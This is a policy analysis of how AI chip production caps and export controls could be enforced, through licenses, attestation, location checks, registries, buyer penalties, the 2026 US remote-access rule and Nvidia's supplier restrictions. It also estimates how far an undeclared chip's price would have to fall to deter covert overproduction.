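Once activated, a chip normally works until it breaks. An operating license would instead let a chip run for a limited time, or do a limited amount of computing, after which the owner would have to request a new license. The owner of an undeclared chip could not get one, and neither could the owner of a licensed chip that had gone missing.

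*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes enforcing chip licenses in firmware, the basic software built into the chip, without a permanent connection to a server. Each license carries a compute budget and applies to one device ID. The ID must be very hard to change, or an owner could use one license for thousands of chips. Owners might also tamper with the meter that tracks the budget, which is hard to prevent in general, according to the paper. Its partial remedy is to take several readings and cancel the remaining budget if they differ.

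License expiry would make theft and diversion less profitable. Suppose a $35,000 chip is useful for five years and loses value evenly over that time. A buyer with three months left on a license they can't renew would get about $1,750 worth of use. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because chips are worth most when they are new. But as with locks, the effect disappears if the chip's designer is willing to supply firmware that doesn't check for a license.

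*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses "metering" in a different sense, to mean counting the operations a chip performs. A compute budget would need that kind of meter. The paper cites a rating of "low technological readiness" for such on-chip mechanisms, because no working prototypes existed.

### What already exists

Erich Grunewald of IAPS says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically, and that companies already use this commercially. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute adds that, according to the company's documentation, Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key.

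Nvidia also sells chips that work with a rough equivalent of the checking server. The fleet-monitoring software it announced in 2025 was optional, and its stated purpose was to keep data centers running efficiently. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, lists a customer's chips by location and includes attestation. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send the data. According to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, the service is free and its agent is open source, but its attestation works only on the two latest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

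On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require its location verification tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning cloud companies that rent out AI chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and supplies data for audits by BIS, the US export-control agency. Those chips are about half a percent of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips in the world. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) says Nvidia has not given a start date or said what happens to companies that refuse.

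| Mechanism | Effect on an undeclared chip | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | None if the cheat copies a valid number | In general use |
| Device identity and attestation | The chip fails a check at the rack | In current Nvidia chips, but with no global registry to check against |
| Active hardware metering | The chip does not work until activated | Published designs; no major AI chip designer has announced a version that restrains its fab |
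| Expiring operating license | The chip stops or slows without renewal | Proposed |
| Ping-based location check | None if the owner keeps the chip offline | Demonstrated on Nvidia's H100; Fleet Intelligence also uses signal delays |

### Checking where a chip is

A location check tests where a chip is as well as which chip it is. Most specialists favor a method in which trusted "landmark" servers at known places send signals to a chip and time its signed replies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the delay sets a maximum distance. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. Ordinary network delays make the estimate coarser, and IAPS puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers. GPS is far more precise,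 but its signals often don't reach inside data centers and are easy to fake.

The most thorough comparison is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In an October interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise listed the five kinds of method they compared:

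- physical inspections
- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, ping-based checks, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also less accurate or harder to verify.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to see which of the two methods would detect more diverted chips for the money. Physical inspections did not beat ping-based checks in any of them, although this result depends on the assumptions in the researchers' cost model. They recommend ping-based checks, with inspectors following up on suspicious cases.

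Estimates of the cost differ. IAPS thought a simple software version could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial." Even the highest estimate is small compared with the $1.43 billion that a fab could gain from 50,000 undeclared B200s.

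CSET also warns that ping-based checks have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News, CSET says the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. A well-resourced adversary might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Nor can the checks identify a chip's user, who may be renting it from another country. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* emphasizes this last objection, noting that a processor in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location is the same in both cases. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as three separate things to verify.

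The objection about users matters less for a production cap than for export controls, because a cap limits the number of chips regardless of who uses them. A more serious limitation for a cap is that the checks work only on chips that respond, so they can show that a licensed chip has moved but cannot find an undeclared chip that its owner keeps offline. They help indirectly, by making it risky to use a licensed chip's identity somewhere else. A 20-mile error hardly matters if the registered chip is in Texas and a chip in Malaysia responds with the same identity. IAPS expects that combining a central registry with location checks would make large-scale deception impractical for most cheats other than states.

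Regular checks would also show which licensed chips had stopped responding. Many would be broken or in storage, but they would include the chips whose identities a cheat would most want to take over. Inspectors could ask owners to produce the unresponsive chips.

### The Chip Security Act and the fear of kill switches

The United States may soon require some of this by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored it in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. His was the last consent the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Act was not yet law on December 5, but *After Jensen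 Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) expected Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year.

The House committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export. Options would include ping-based checks and on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the audits need only be "periodic," so an owner who knew the date could move chips out beforehand. This is a fair point, because random timing makes inspections hard to prepare for. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, reports that smugglers have also used fake compliance audits, in cases that came to light in March 2026.

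In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Its decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes his account easier to believe.

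Nvidia's better-known objection is about control, and its slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Chinese authorities had questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company feared that foreign customers would stop trusting them. Transformer also describes a worry that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

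Supporters of the Act reply that it requires none of these things. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." The fund goes too far when it says that the Act forbids such mechanisms, because the clause means only that the Act does not require them. But the main reply is right, since a chip that signs a random number gives nobody the power to switch it off.

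The same reply would not work for expiring licenses. An expiring license is a delayed kill switch, because whoever controls renewals could shut down a company's or a country's AI computing by refusing them. IAPS discusses a similar feature, region locking, which would disable or slow a chip whose location nobody could verify. If renewals needed the approval of the draft treaty's executive council, the United States and China could each veto renewals for the other's chips. One-time activation at the factory is less dangerous because nobody can revoke it. That makes it easier to include in an agreement between rivals, though it gives inspectors no control over a chip that someone diverts later.

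### False entries

All these checks compare a chip with its registry entry, so they fail if the entry is false. Someone who can't forge a chip's identity may be able to get a real one by deceiving or bribing the people who issue them.

Scrapped chips are an obvious source of valid serial numbers. Their device identities are much harder to reuse, because the secret key stays inside the chip. But any registry needs a way to enter replacements for broken chips, and a corrupt repair shop could enter an undeclared chip as the replacement. To prevent this, the registry's operator could require every replacement to already have its own certificate, issued under the cap.

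False reports of destruction could do more damage. If the cap lets fabs replace the chips that owners retire, an owner who claims to have destroyed 1,000 chips creates room for 1,000 new ones. The old chips still work, and the owner can sell them to someone inspectors can't reach. They would be hard to sell to a lawful buyer, who would first check the registry and find them listed as destroyed. A plant that overstates its scrap would have working chips to sell but no certificates for them, so it would need an accomplice among the people who sign them.

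Officials who can add chips to the registry will be worth bribing. At $25,000 an entry, an official who added only 40 chips would create $1 million in value. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter afterward, and *ICtoken* also uses one. That would stop an official from quietly changing old entries, but not from adding false ones, which would then be just as hard to alter. Requiring two officials from rival governments to approve every batch would be more useful, as would comparing the number of certificates with the cap and with the count of finished chips. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest, and the same reasoning applies to whoever issues identities.

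False entries can let illegal goods pass through a registry with their paperwork in order, as has happened in Brazil's timber trade. A logging permit in the Brazilian Amazon allows the holder to cut a certain volume of each tree species, based on a survey of the trees on the site. If the survey overstates the volume, the holder has credits left over after logging and can use them to sell timber cut illegally elsewhere. In *Fake Legal Logging in the Brazilian Amazon* (2018), Pedro Brancalion and colleagues compared the volumes in permits from the eastern Amazon with estimates from Brazil's national forest inventory. The permits strongly overstated the volumes of high-value species, and the researchers' visits to logging sites confirmed fraud for the most valuable ones.

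A chip registry would have some advantages over Brazil's timber credit system. Each chip would have its own key, whereas timber credits are volumes, so a surplus from one forest can cover logs from any other. Three memory makers can also report how many memory stacks they shipped, while a forest survey depends on one engineer's judgment. But both systems are weak at the start, when officials accept a producer's estimate that every later document then matches. In Brazil, estimates were most exaggerated where the timber was most valuable, and under a cap the temptation to misreport would likewise grow with the price of chips. Inspectors could check whether a plant reports more scrap whenever chip prices rise. That pattern could be due to chance or false reporting, so they should count the rejected chips themselves.

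## What duties and penalties could fall on buyers and data centers?

Recognizing an undeclared chip does nothing to its price unless somebody then loses something for having it. Governments would have to put duties on buyers and data centers, and decide how to treat people who break them by mistake. One workable arrangement, starting with the narrowest duty, would be:

| Duty | Who would bear it | Would liability require knowledge? | What an offender could lose |
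|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a chip before buying it | Buyers and resellers | No, but a recorded clean lookup is a defense | The chip, a fine, access to licensed chips |
| Register installed chips | Owners | No, with leniency for clerical errors | The same, plus loans and insurance |
| Refuse to host undeclared chips | Data centers that house other companies' servers | No, but the data center must have skipped a required check | Fines, tenants, permission to house AI chips |
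| Check where rented computing time comes from | Cloud customers | Yes, including deliberate failure to ask | Fines and cloud contracts, since the customer holds no chip |

A buyer can look up a chip in seconds, so a government could fairly impose strict liability, punishing anyone who buys an undeclared chip even if the buyer didn't know it was undeclared. If liability required knowledge, buyers would have a reason not to look. The exception is a buyer who looked and found a convincing false entry, because punishing that buyer would discourage honest trade without making anyone more careful.

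The duty to register also applies to owners who never bought their chips on the market, such as a fab that puts its extra output in its own data center. Strict liability is harsher here, because an operator with 100,000 chips will always have some wrong entries. A late or misplaced entry could carry a small fine, with heavy penalties reserved for chips without a valid identity.

Many data centers only rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. These data centers may have no right to open a customer's cabinet, but they could add that right to their leases and test a sample of the chips. Those that did would not be liable for undeclared chips the sample missed. Cutting off their supply of licensed chips would not punish them, because they don't buy any.

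Lenders and insurers could penalize owners of undeclared chips without waiting for an inspector. Companies that rent out AI chips often borrow against them, and a bank can ask for registry numbers before it lends. An undeclared chip is poor collateral because the bank could not sell it openly if the borrower defaulted. An insurer could also refuse to pay for unregistered chips lost in a fire. These penalties would most affect fast-growing companies with large debts and would have little effect on a buyer who pays cash.

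### General Prohibition Ten

The nearest existing law is General Prohibition Ten (GP10), part of the US Export Administration Regulations. GP10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use, transport or service an item they know has been, or is about to be, exported in violation of those regulations. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, explains that knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, so a buyer who suspects a violation and deliberately avoids asking is also liable.

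Penalties include prison, fines and loss of export privileges. In 2025 the maximum administrative fine for each violation was the greater of about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, so the buyer of a single $35,000 chip could be fined more than ten times its price. Losing export privileges could be worse for a foreign data center, because suppliers could no longer send it chips under American export controls.

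For years GP10 mattered mostly to companies that had reported their own violations. According to Lichtenbaum, a company that discovered it had exported an item illegally could not do anything further with it without a waiver from BIS, the US export-control agency. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS began publishing a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia or Belarus in violation of US controls. The list grew to hundreds of aircraft, and anyone who serviced one could no longer claim ignorance. BIS declared the planes effectively grounded for international flights from Russia.

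BIS's aircraft list did part of what a chip registry would do, since it gave everyone in an industry the same information at once. But it was a list of forbidden items, like a list of stolen phones. BIS could compile it only because the planes had known registration numbers and flew in public, so nobody could compile a similar list of secretly made chips.

As it stands, GP10 would not cover covert overproduction, because it punishes dealings in goods that violate export rules, and a fab could exceed a treaty's cap without violating those rules. BIS could close this gap fairly easily, since it already claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. If it required a valid registry number to export or transfer these chips, GP10 would apply to every later buyer who knew that the number was missing.

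### The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

In 2025 BIS extended the method from individual aircraft to whole chip models. Huawei's alleged use of front companies to buy from TSMC had made it hard to tell which of its Ascend processors were lawful. The scheme came to light in October 2024, when the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order reportedly matched the die, and the US government added Sophgo to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025.

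On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) named three models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and applied the same presumption to any comparable chip from a company headquartered in China. The agency reasoned that the chips were probably designed with American software or made on equipment derived from American technology. If so, the designer would have needed a US license to send its files to the fab, and the fab would have needed another to send back the chips, so chips made without those licenses were illegal from the start.

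The guidance shifted much of the work to the buyer, who was to confirm with the supplier that both licenses existed before doing anything with the chip. BIS exempted only people who obtained a chip to analyze or test it. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* points out that the warning covered foreigners as well as Americans.

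BIS officials then read the guidance broadly. According to Lichtenbaum, they told industry groups that a company could be liable for supplying a part that someone else would put into a server with an Ascend chip, or for updating software that supports the chip. He finds the legal basis unclear, because the supplier of a part is arguably not using or servicing the illegal chip itself. That seems right. If the drafters of a treaty wanted to cut undeclared chips off from boards, networking and software, they would do better to state this in the text.

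BIS's original announcement went further than the guidance, stating that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Within days BIS replaced this sentence with a warning about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, but the threatened penalties stayed the same. The new wording fits GP10 better, because a user who doesn't know of a violation does not break that rule.

China objected to the softer version too. On May 21, its Ministry of Commerce said that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A company with business in both countries could then face punishment in the United States for using the chips and in China for refusing them. A chip registry would create the same conflict if a large country stayed out of it and punished companies for complying.

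There is little evidence that the warning deterred buyers outside China. The best-known case is Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced on May 19, 2025, that a national AI project would run on Ascend chips. A day later her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei, and the trade ministry called the project a private venture. The reversal shows that the warning could embarrass a government, but not that anyone canceled an order. Huawei also had few Ascend chips to spare for export, so the episode is weak evidence of how a penalty on buyers would work against a seller with plenty of stock.

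### The US rule of November 2026

GP10 applies to goods, so for a long time a foreign company could avoid it by renting chips. In 2009 BIS took the position that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. In May 2025 BIS first warned that chip exports to cloud providers might need a license if the chips would help train AI models for Chinese companies, as Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* reports.

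A firmer rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 330 B200s. That is nearly 50 times the 16-H100 threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

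Liability again depends on knowledge. The seller needs a license if it knows, at the time of the deal, that the data center will exceed the threshold for such customers. But the rule also directs data centers, foreign fabs and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including indirect owners, and a company that doesn't will struggle to claim later that it didn't know.

The rule can apply to transfers after the first sale, even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original deal. For example, it can apply when a data center buys chips for European customers and later gives the capacity to Chinese ones. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions," so the regulation already includes the penalty a registry would use, the loss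 of future chips. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt from the license requirement.

A second part covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any of the five. Sales to companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing for the whole country. A treaty could allow similar measures against a country whose data centers take in undeclared chips.

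The third part applies to fabs and packagers. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required fabs to presume that advanced dies are controlled AI chips if the US government has not approved their designer. A fab can overcome this presumption in several ways, such as by having a trusted packager confirm a low transistor count. The new rule removes some of these options for designers that are based in, or have parent companies in, countries that need a license for AI chips. It should make front-company schemes like the one behind the Ascend dies harder to repeat. It does little about a fab that makes extra copies of an approved customer's design, because the designer passes every check.

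In some ways the rule works like a partial registry. Exporters report certain sales, fabs distinguish approved designers from the rest, and the duties stay with a chip as it changes hands. But a license covers a transaction, not an individual chip. Buyers have no list where they can look up a chip they are offered, and inspectors have no total to compare with a fab's output. The rule also doesn't cap the number of chips, so selling a thousand extra to an American company doesn't violate it. A lawful chip can still become a problem when a Chinese customer logs in to use it remotely.

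The rule's legal footing may matter to anyone who wants to copy it. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data-center deals "contestable," and Nvidia has asked Congress to give the remote-access rules a basis in statute. A rule is easier to challenge, and easier for the next administration to withdraw, if the agency that issued it had held the opposite view for 17 years.

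### When the supplier makes the rules

A company can refuse a customer without proving anything in court. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region had to join Nvidia's monitoring program, Fleet Intelligence, to become official partners. By the end of the month, Nvidia had extended the requirement to all foreign neoclouds. It also visits customers' sites to check that delivered chips are still there.

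Nvidia has also limited whom its partners may serve. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes an instruction to cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction orally and applied it only to new contracts. The company neither confirmed nor denied it. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further after the November rule and told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms. *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) carried a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop all shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

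The sellers' condition is much stricter than the law, which allows up to 330 B200s' worth of Chinese business at a data center without a license. One would expect sellers to be overcautious when they face large penalties and can't be sure what their customers will do. A registry would benefit from the same caution, because lawful buyers would avoid doubtful chips even when the chance of punishment was small. But this caution also burdens honest customers. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, said that customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening now faced a new layer of compliance. He worried about "vilifying an entire region." He also said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get chips approved, so the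 prospect of future supply does change behavior.

Private rules have limits. An auditor can't check a spoken instruction, and a supplier that profits from every sale may enforce its rules only while the US government is monitoring it. The smugglers may also be people inside the supply chain. Earlier in 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China. If a designer took part in covert overproduction, it would be unlikely to report its own customers.

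### Support and independent repair

Nvidia also withholds service from smuggled products. It said in July 2025 that it supports only authorized products, and that building data centers from smuggled ones makes no technical or economic sense. An owner without support has no warranty, no replacement parts from Nvidia, and no help when a large cluster malfunctions.

Independent workshops in China replace part of this. Reuters reported the same month that about a dozen small companies, many of them in Shenzhen, were repairing banned Nvidia chips. One said it handled up to 500 a month and had built a room of 256 servers to test its repairs under realistic conditions. The shops fixed fans, circuit boards and memory, typically for the equivalent of $1,400 to $2,800 per repair.

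At such prices, losing the warranty takes little off a chip's value. If one chip in ten failed each year and every repair cost $2,800, the owner would pay an average of $280 per chip per year, less than 1 percent of a $35,000 price. The actual cost is higher because some chips cannot be repaired and a whole server may sit idle while one of its chips is being fixed. Workshops also cannot write new firmware or fix security flaws in it. A company that trains models on thousands of chips at once would need the maker's engineers far more than one that runs finished models on single servers.

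The repair trade grew because many banned chips were already in China, so a new type of undeclared chip would have fewer spare parts and fewer people who knew how to fix it. But if the fab had copied a popular licensed model, existing repair shops could fix the copies from the first day. Refusing support is worth doing because it costs the designer almost nothing, but it would not make undeclared chips worthless.

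### Large companies and disposable ones

A large cloud company could lose far more by being cut off from licensed chips than it would gain by using undeclared ones. Suppose it buys 200,000 licensed chips a year and earns $10,000 on each over the chip's life. Losing its supply for a year would cost it $2 billion. If it could gain $10 million by adding 1,000 undeclared chips, even a one-in-200 chance of getting caught would cancel the gain, before any fine. Such a company also has outside auditors, lenders who read its accounts, and thousands of employees who might talk.

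The threat of a cutoff deters a company only if it believes the government would carry it out. Cutting off a company that runs computers for hospitals and banks would hurt those customers, so officials might settle for a fine. A partial penalty would be more credible, such as taking away 10 percent of the company's allocation for a year and giving it to competitors. In the example, that would still cost the company $200 million, 20 times the gain.

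A company newly set up to buy 1,000 undeclared chips would have no licensed supply to lose and no money apart from the chips. If inspectors seized them, the owner could let the company go bankrupt and start another. With a one-in-five chance of seizure before the chips do any useful work, the owner would still pay up to $28,000 for a chip worth $35,000 in use. If seizure came a year later, the owner could pay more, having had a year's use. Raising the fine from $100,000 to $10 million per chip would not lower these amounts, because the company could pay neither fine.

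When a company is disposable, governments can target people and assets that are harder to replace. They could make directors and parent companies personally liable, or require a deposit from any new company that wants to install AI chips. The duty on landlords also helps. 1,000 B200s need roughly two megawatts of power (based on one megawatt per 1,000 H100s), which means a building, a power contract and usually a landlord who plans to stay in business. That landlord fears a fine even though the disposable company may not. An owner with a private building and a friendly local government also escapes this pressure.

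### Renting out undeclared chips

The owner of an undeclared chip can rent it out instead of selling it, possibly to lawful companies that would never have bought the chip. If a B200 rents for $3 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time, it earns about $18,400 a year before running costs, so two years of rent would exceed the $35,000 price of a licensed chip. If customers never ask which chips they are using, a host that can hide its hardware will pay almost as much for an undeclared chip as for a licensed one.

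Rented computing time is hard to police because it leaves no object behind. An inspector can find a chip in a rack months after its sale, but the only trace of a rental may be a log that the host controls. A broker can buy time from several hosts, combine it and resell it under its own name. The customer may be on another continent, behind a front company, and seizure is useless once they have the results.

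Customers who rent a whole server could check for themselves whether its chips are licensed by requesting attestation from each chip, as an inspector would at the rack. A dishonest host might pass the request to a licensed chip elsewhere, so the customer's encrypted connection has to use a key that only the responding chip holds. This ensures that the work can run only on that chip. But many customers just send questions to an AI model and pay for the answers, without ever communicating with the chip that computes them. For them, a sensible duty would be to buy only from providers whose data centers are registered.

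Inspectors could also audit a host's sales. A host with 1,000 registered chips can sell at most 8.76 million chip-hours in a year, so invoices for 10 million would mean it had bought time from someone else or was running undeclared chips. This check can miss undeclared chips because few hosts sell all their available hours. If the registered chips are busy 70 percent of the time, the host could run another 300 undeclared chips around the clock without its sales exceeding the maximum.

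Buyers can also get around a limit by splitting their purchases. The November rule counts all of a data center's Chinese customers together, and treats separate sites as one if their operators have networked them to work as a unit. Ten unconnected data centers could each stay just below the threshold and together give one Chinese company about 3,300 B200s without a license. The company could not easily join them for a single large training run, but it could run finished models on them, since each request needs only a few chips. The rule therefore works mainly through the supply of hardware, because BIS cannot watch every rented hour but can stop the next shipment to a data center it suspects.

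## How far would the price of an undeclared chip have to fall?

A buyer considering an undeclared chip can add up the fines, the risk of seizure and the other drawbacks, and compare the total with the money saved. Suppose a lawful buyer can get a licensed chip at price L. For an undeclared chip that computes equally well, that buyer will pay at most

L − (qB + s + h)

Here q is the chance that inspectors catch the buyer, B is the buyer's penalty per chip, s is the support and resale value that an undeclared chip lacks, and h is the cost of hiding it. The terms in brackets add up to the discount the buyer needs. If the seller offers less, the buyer will choose a licensed chip.

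Here q is the chance that inspectors find the chip at any point while the buyer owns it. If they have a 5 percent chance of finding it each year, q is about 19 percent over four years. It also depends heavily on where the chip is, and could be close to 1 at a declared data center where inspectors check random samples but may be close to zero in a hidden building.

The penalty B includes the loss of the seized chip. Early in its life, the chip is worth about L to the buyer, even if the buyer paid much less for it. A $100,000 penalty might therefore combine a $40,000 chip with $60,000 in fines and lost supply.

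The other two terms are smaller. If a licensed chip resells for $10,000 after three years and an undeclared one for $5,000, s is $5,000 plus the value of the lost support. The hiding cost h might include a separate room, false invoices, and a network that keeps the undeclared chips apart from the ones inspectors see.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a licensed chip sells for $40,000 and costs $8,000 to make. A fab secretly makes 100,000 extra chips, and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of catching it. These figures are illustrative, though the price and cost are close to current ones.

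Without a registry, buyers have no reason to demand a discount, so the fab gains

100,000 × ($40,000 − $8,000) = $3.2 billion

At a 30 percent chance of detection, only a penalty above $3.2 billion / 0.3, or $10.7 billion, will deter it.

Now suppose governments set up a registry. Buyers face a 20 percent chance of a $100,000 penalty, and lost support, resale and hiding cost them another $7,000 per chip. The most they will pay is

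$40,000 − (0.2 × $100,000 + $7,000) = $13,000

The fab's gain drops to $0.5 billion, and a penalty of $1.7 billion is enough to deter it.

| Chance of catching the buyer (q) | Buyer's highest bid | Fab's gain | Penalty needed to deter the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registry | $40,000 | $3.2 billion | $10.7 billion |
| 0 | $33,000 | $2.5 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 0.10 | $23,000 | $1.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
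| 0.20 | $13,000 | $0.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 0.25 | $8,000 | None | None |

At q = 0.25 the bid equals the production cost, and the fab has nothing to gain. The same is true whenever q times B reaches $25,000, as with a one-in-two chance of a $50,000 penalty or a one-in-40 chance of a $1 million penalty. Raising B looks cheaper than raising q, since it takes only a change in the law, while raising q takes inspectors. But a very large B deters only buyers who could pay it.

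More generally, removing the profit means pushing the price down from L to the production cost c, a fall of 1 − c/L. If a chip costs a fifth of its price to make, the price has to fall by 80 percent. If the registry only halved the price, to $20,000, the fab would still gain $1.2 billion.

A smaller fall can be enough if governments also punish the fab. Suppose they could credibly threaten it with a $3 billion penalty. At a 30 percent chance of detection, that would deter any gain below $900 million, or $9,000 per chip. The price would then have to fall to $17,000, a drop of about 58 percent.

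The fab may also receive less than the buyer pays. It would probably need traders to find customers, move the chips and supply false papers. If the traders took $5,000 per chip out of a $13,000 sale, the fab would only cover its costs. Buyers could also bargain the price down, since a fab with secret chips can't advertise for better offers.

### What a chip costs, and who keeps the margin

The 80 percent target depends on the ratio of production cost to price, which outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to make, or 16 to 21 percent of its $30,000 to $40,000 selling price, so the price would have to fall by 79 to 84 percent to match that cost. The investment firm Raymond James, cited by TechRadar, estimates the cost at more than $6,000 for the B200 and $3,320 for the older H100. The H100 sold for $25,000 to $40,000 at peak demand, so its price would have had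 to fall by about 90 percent.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a less extreme ratio. NVIDIA's results for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026 show a gross margin of 74.8 percent, so its cost of sales was about a quarter of revenue. The company expects a margin of 71 to 72 percent in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But these margins cover everything Nvidia sells, including servers and racks, whose other parts probably have lower margins than the chips. They are a better guide for a designer that secretly sells whole racks than for a fab that sells chips.

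Memory is making chips more expensive to produce. Epoch AI priced the B200's memory at $14 to $17 per gigabyte. Zafar (2026), in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports that the brokerage Bernstein expects $53 per gigabyte for HBM4, the memory in Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Memory of all kinds would then account for 35 percent of a rack's price in 2027, or $3.2 million of $9.1 million.

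A higher cost ratio lowers the percentage by which the price must fall, but it may not make the registry's job easier. Zafar says Nvidia is passing the whole increase in memory prices on to customers. Suppose the chip in the example has 192 gigabytes of memory, like the B200, and memory rises from $15 to $53 per gigabyte. The chip would then cost about $15,300 to make and sell for about $47,300. Its price would have to fall by only 68 percent before the profit disappeared, but that is still a discount of $32,000. Fines and hiding costs are sums of money, so the dollar gap between L and c is a better target for policy than the ratio.

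That gap may well grow with each generation. The Russian trade-press article *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) gives analysts' estimates of about $4 million for a rack of Blackwell Ultra chips, $6 million to $9 million for Rubin, and $21 million for the later Rubin Ultra. At 72 chips per rack, that is about $56,000 per Blackwell Ultra chip and $83,000 to $125,000 per Rubin chip. These figures overstate L because the rack price also covers ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Still, a penalty large enough for the B200 could be too small for its successors.

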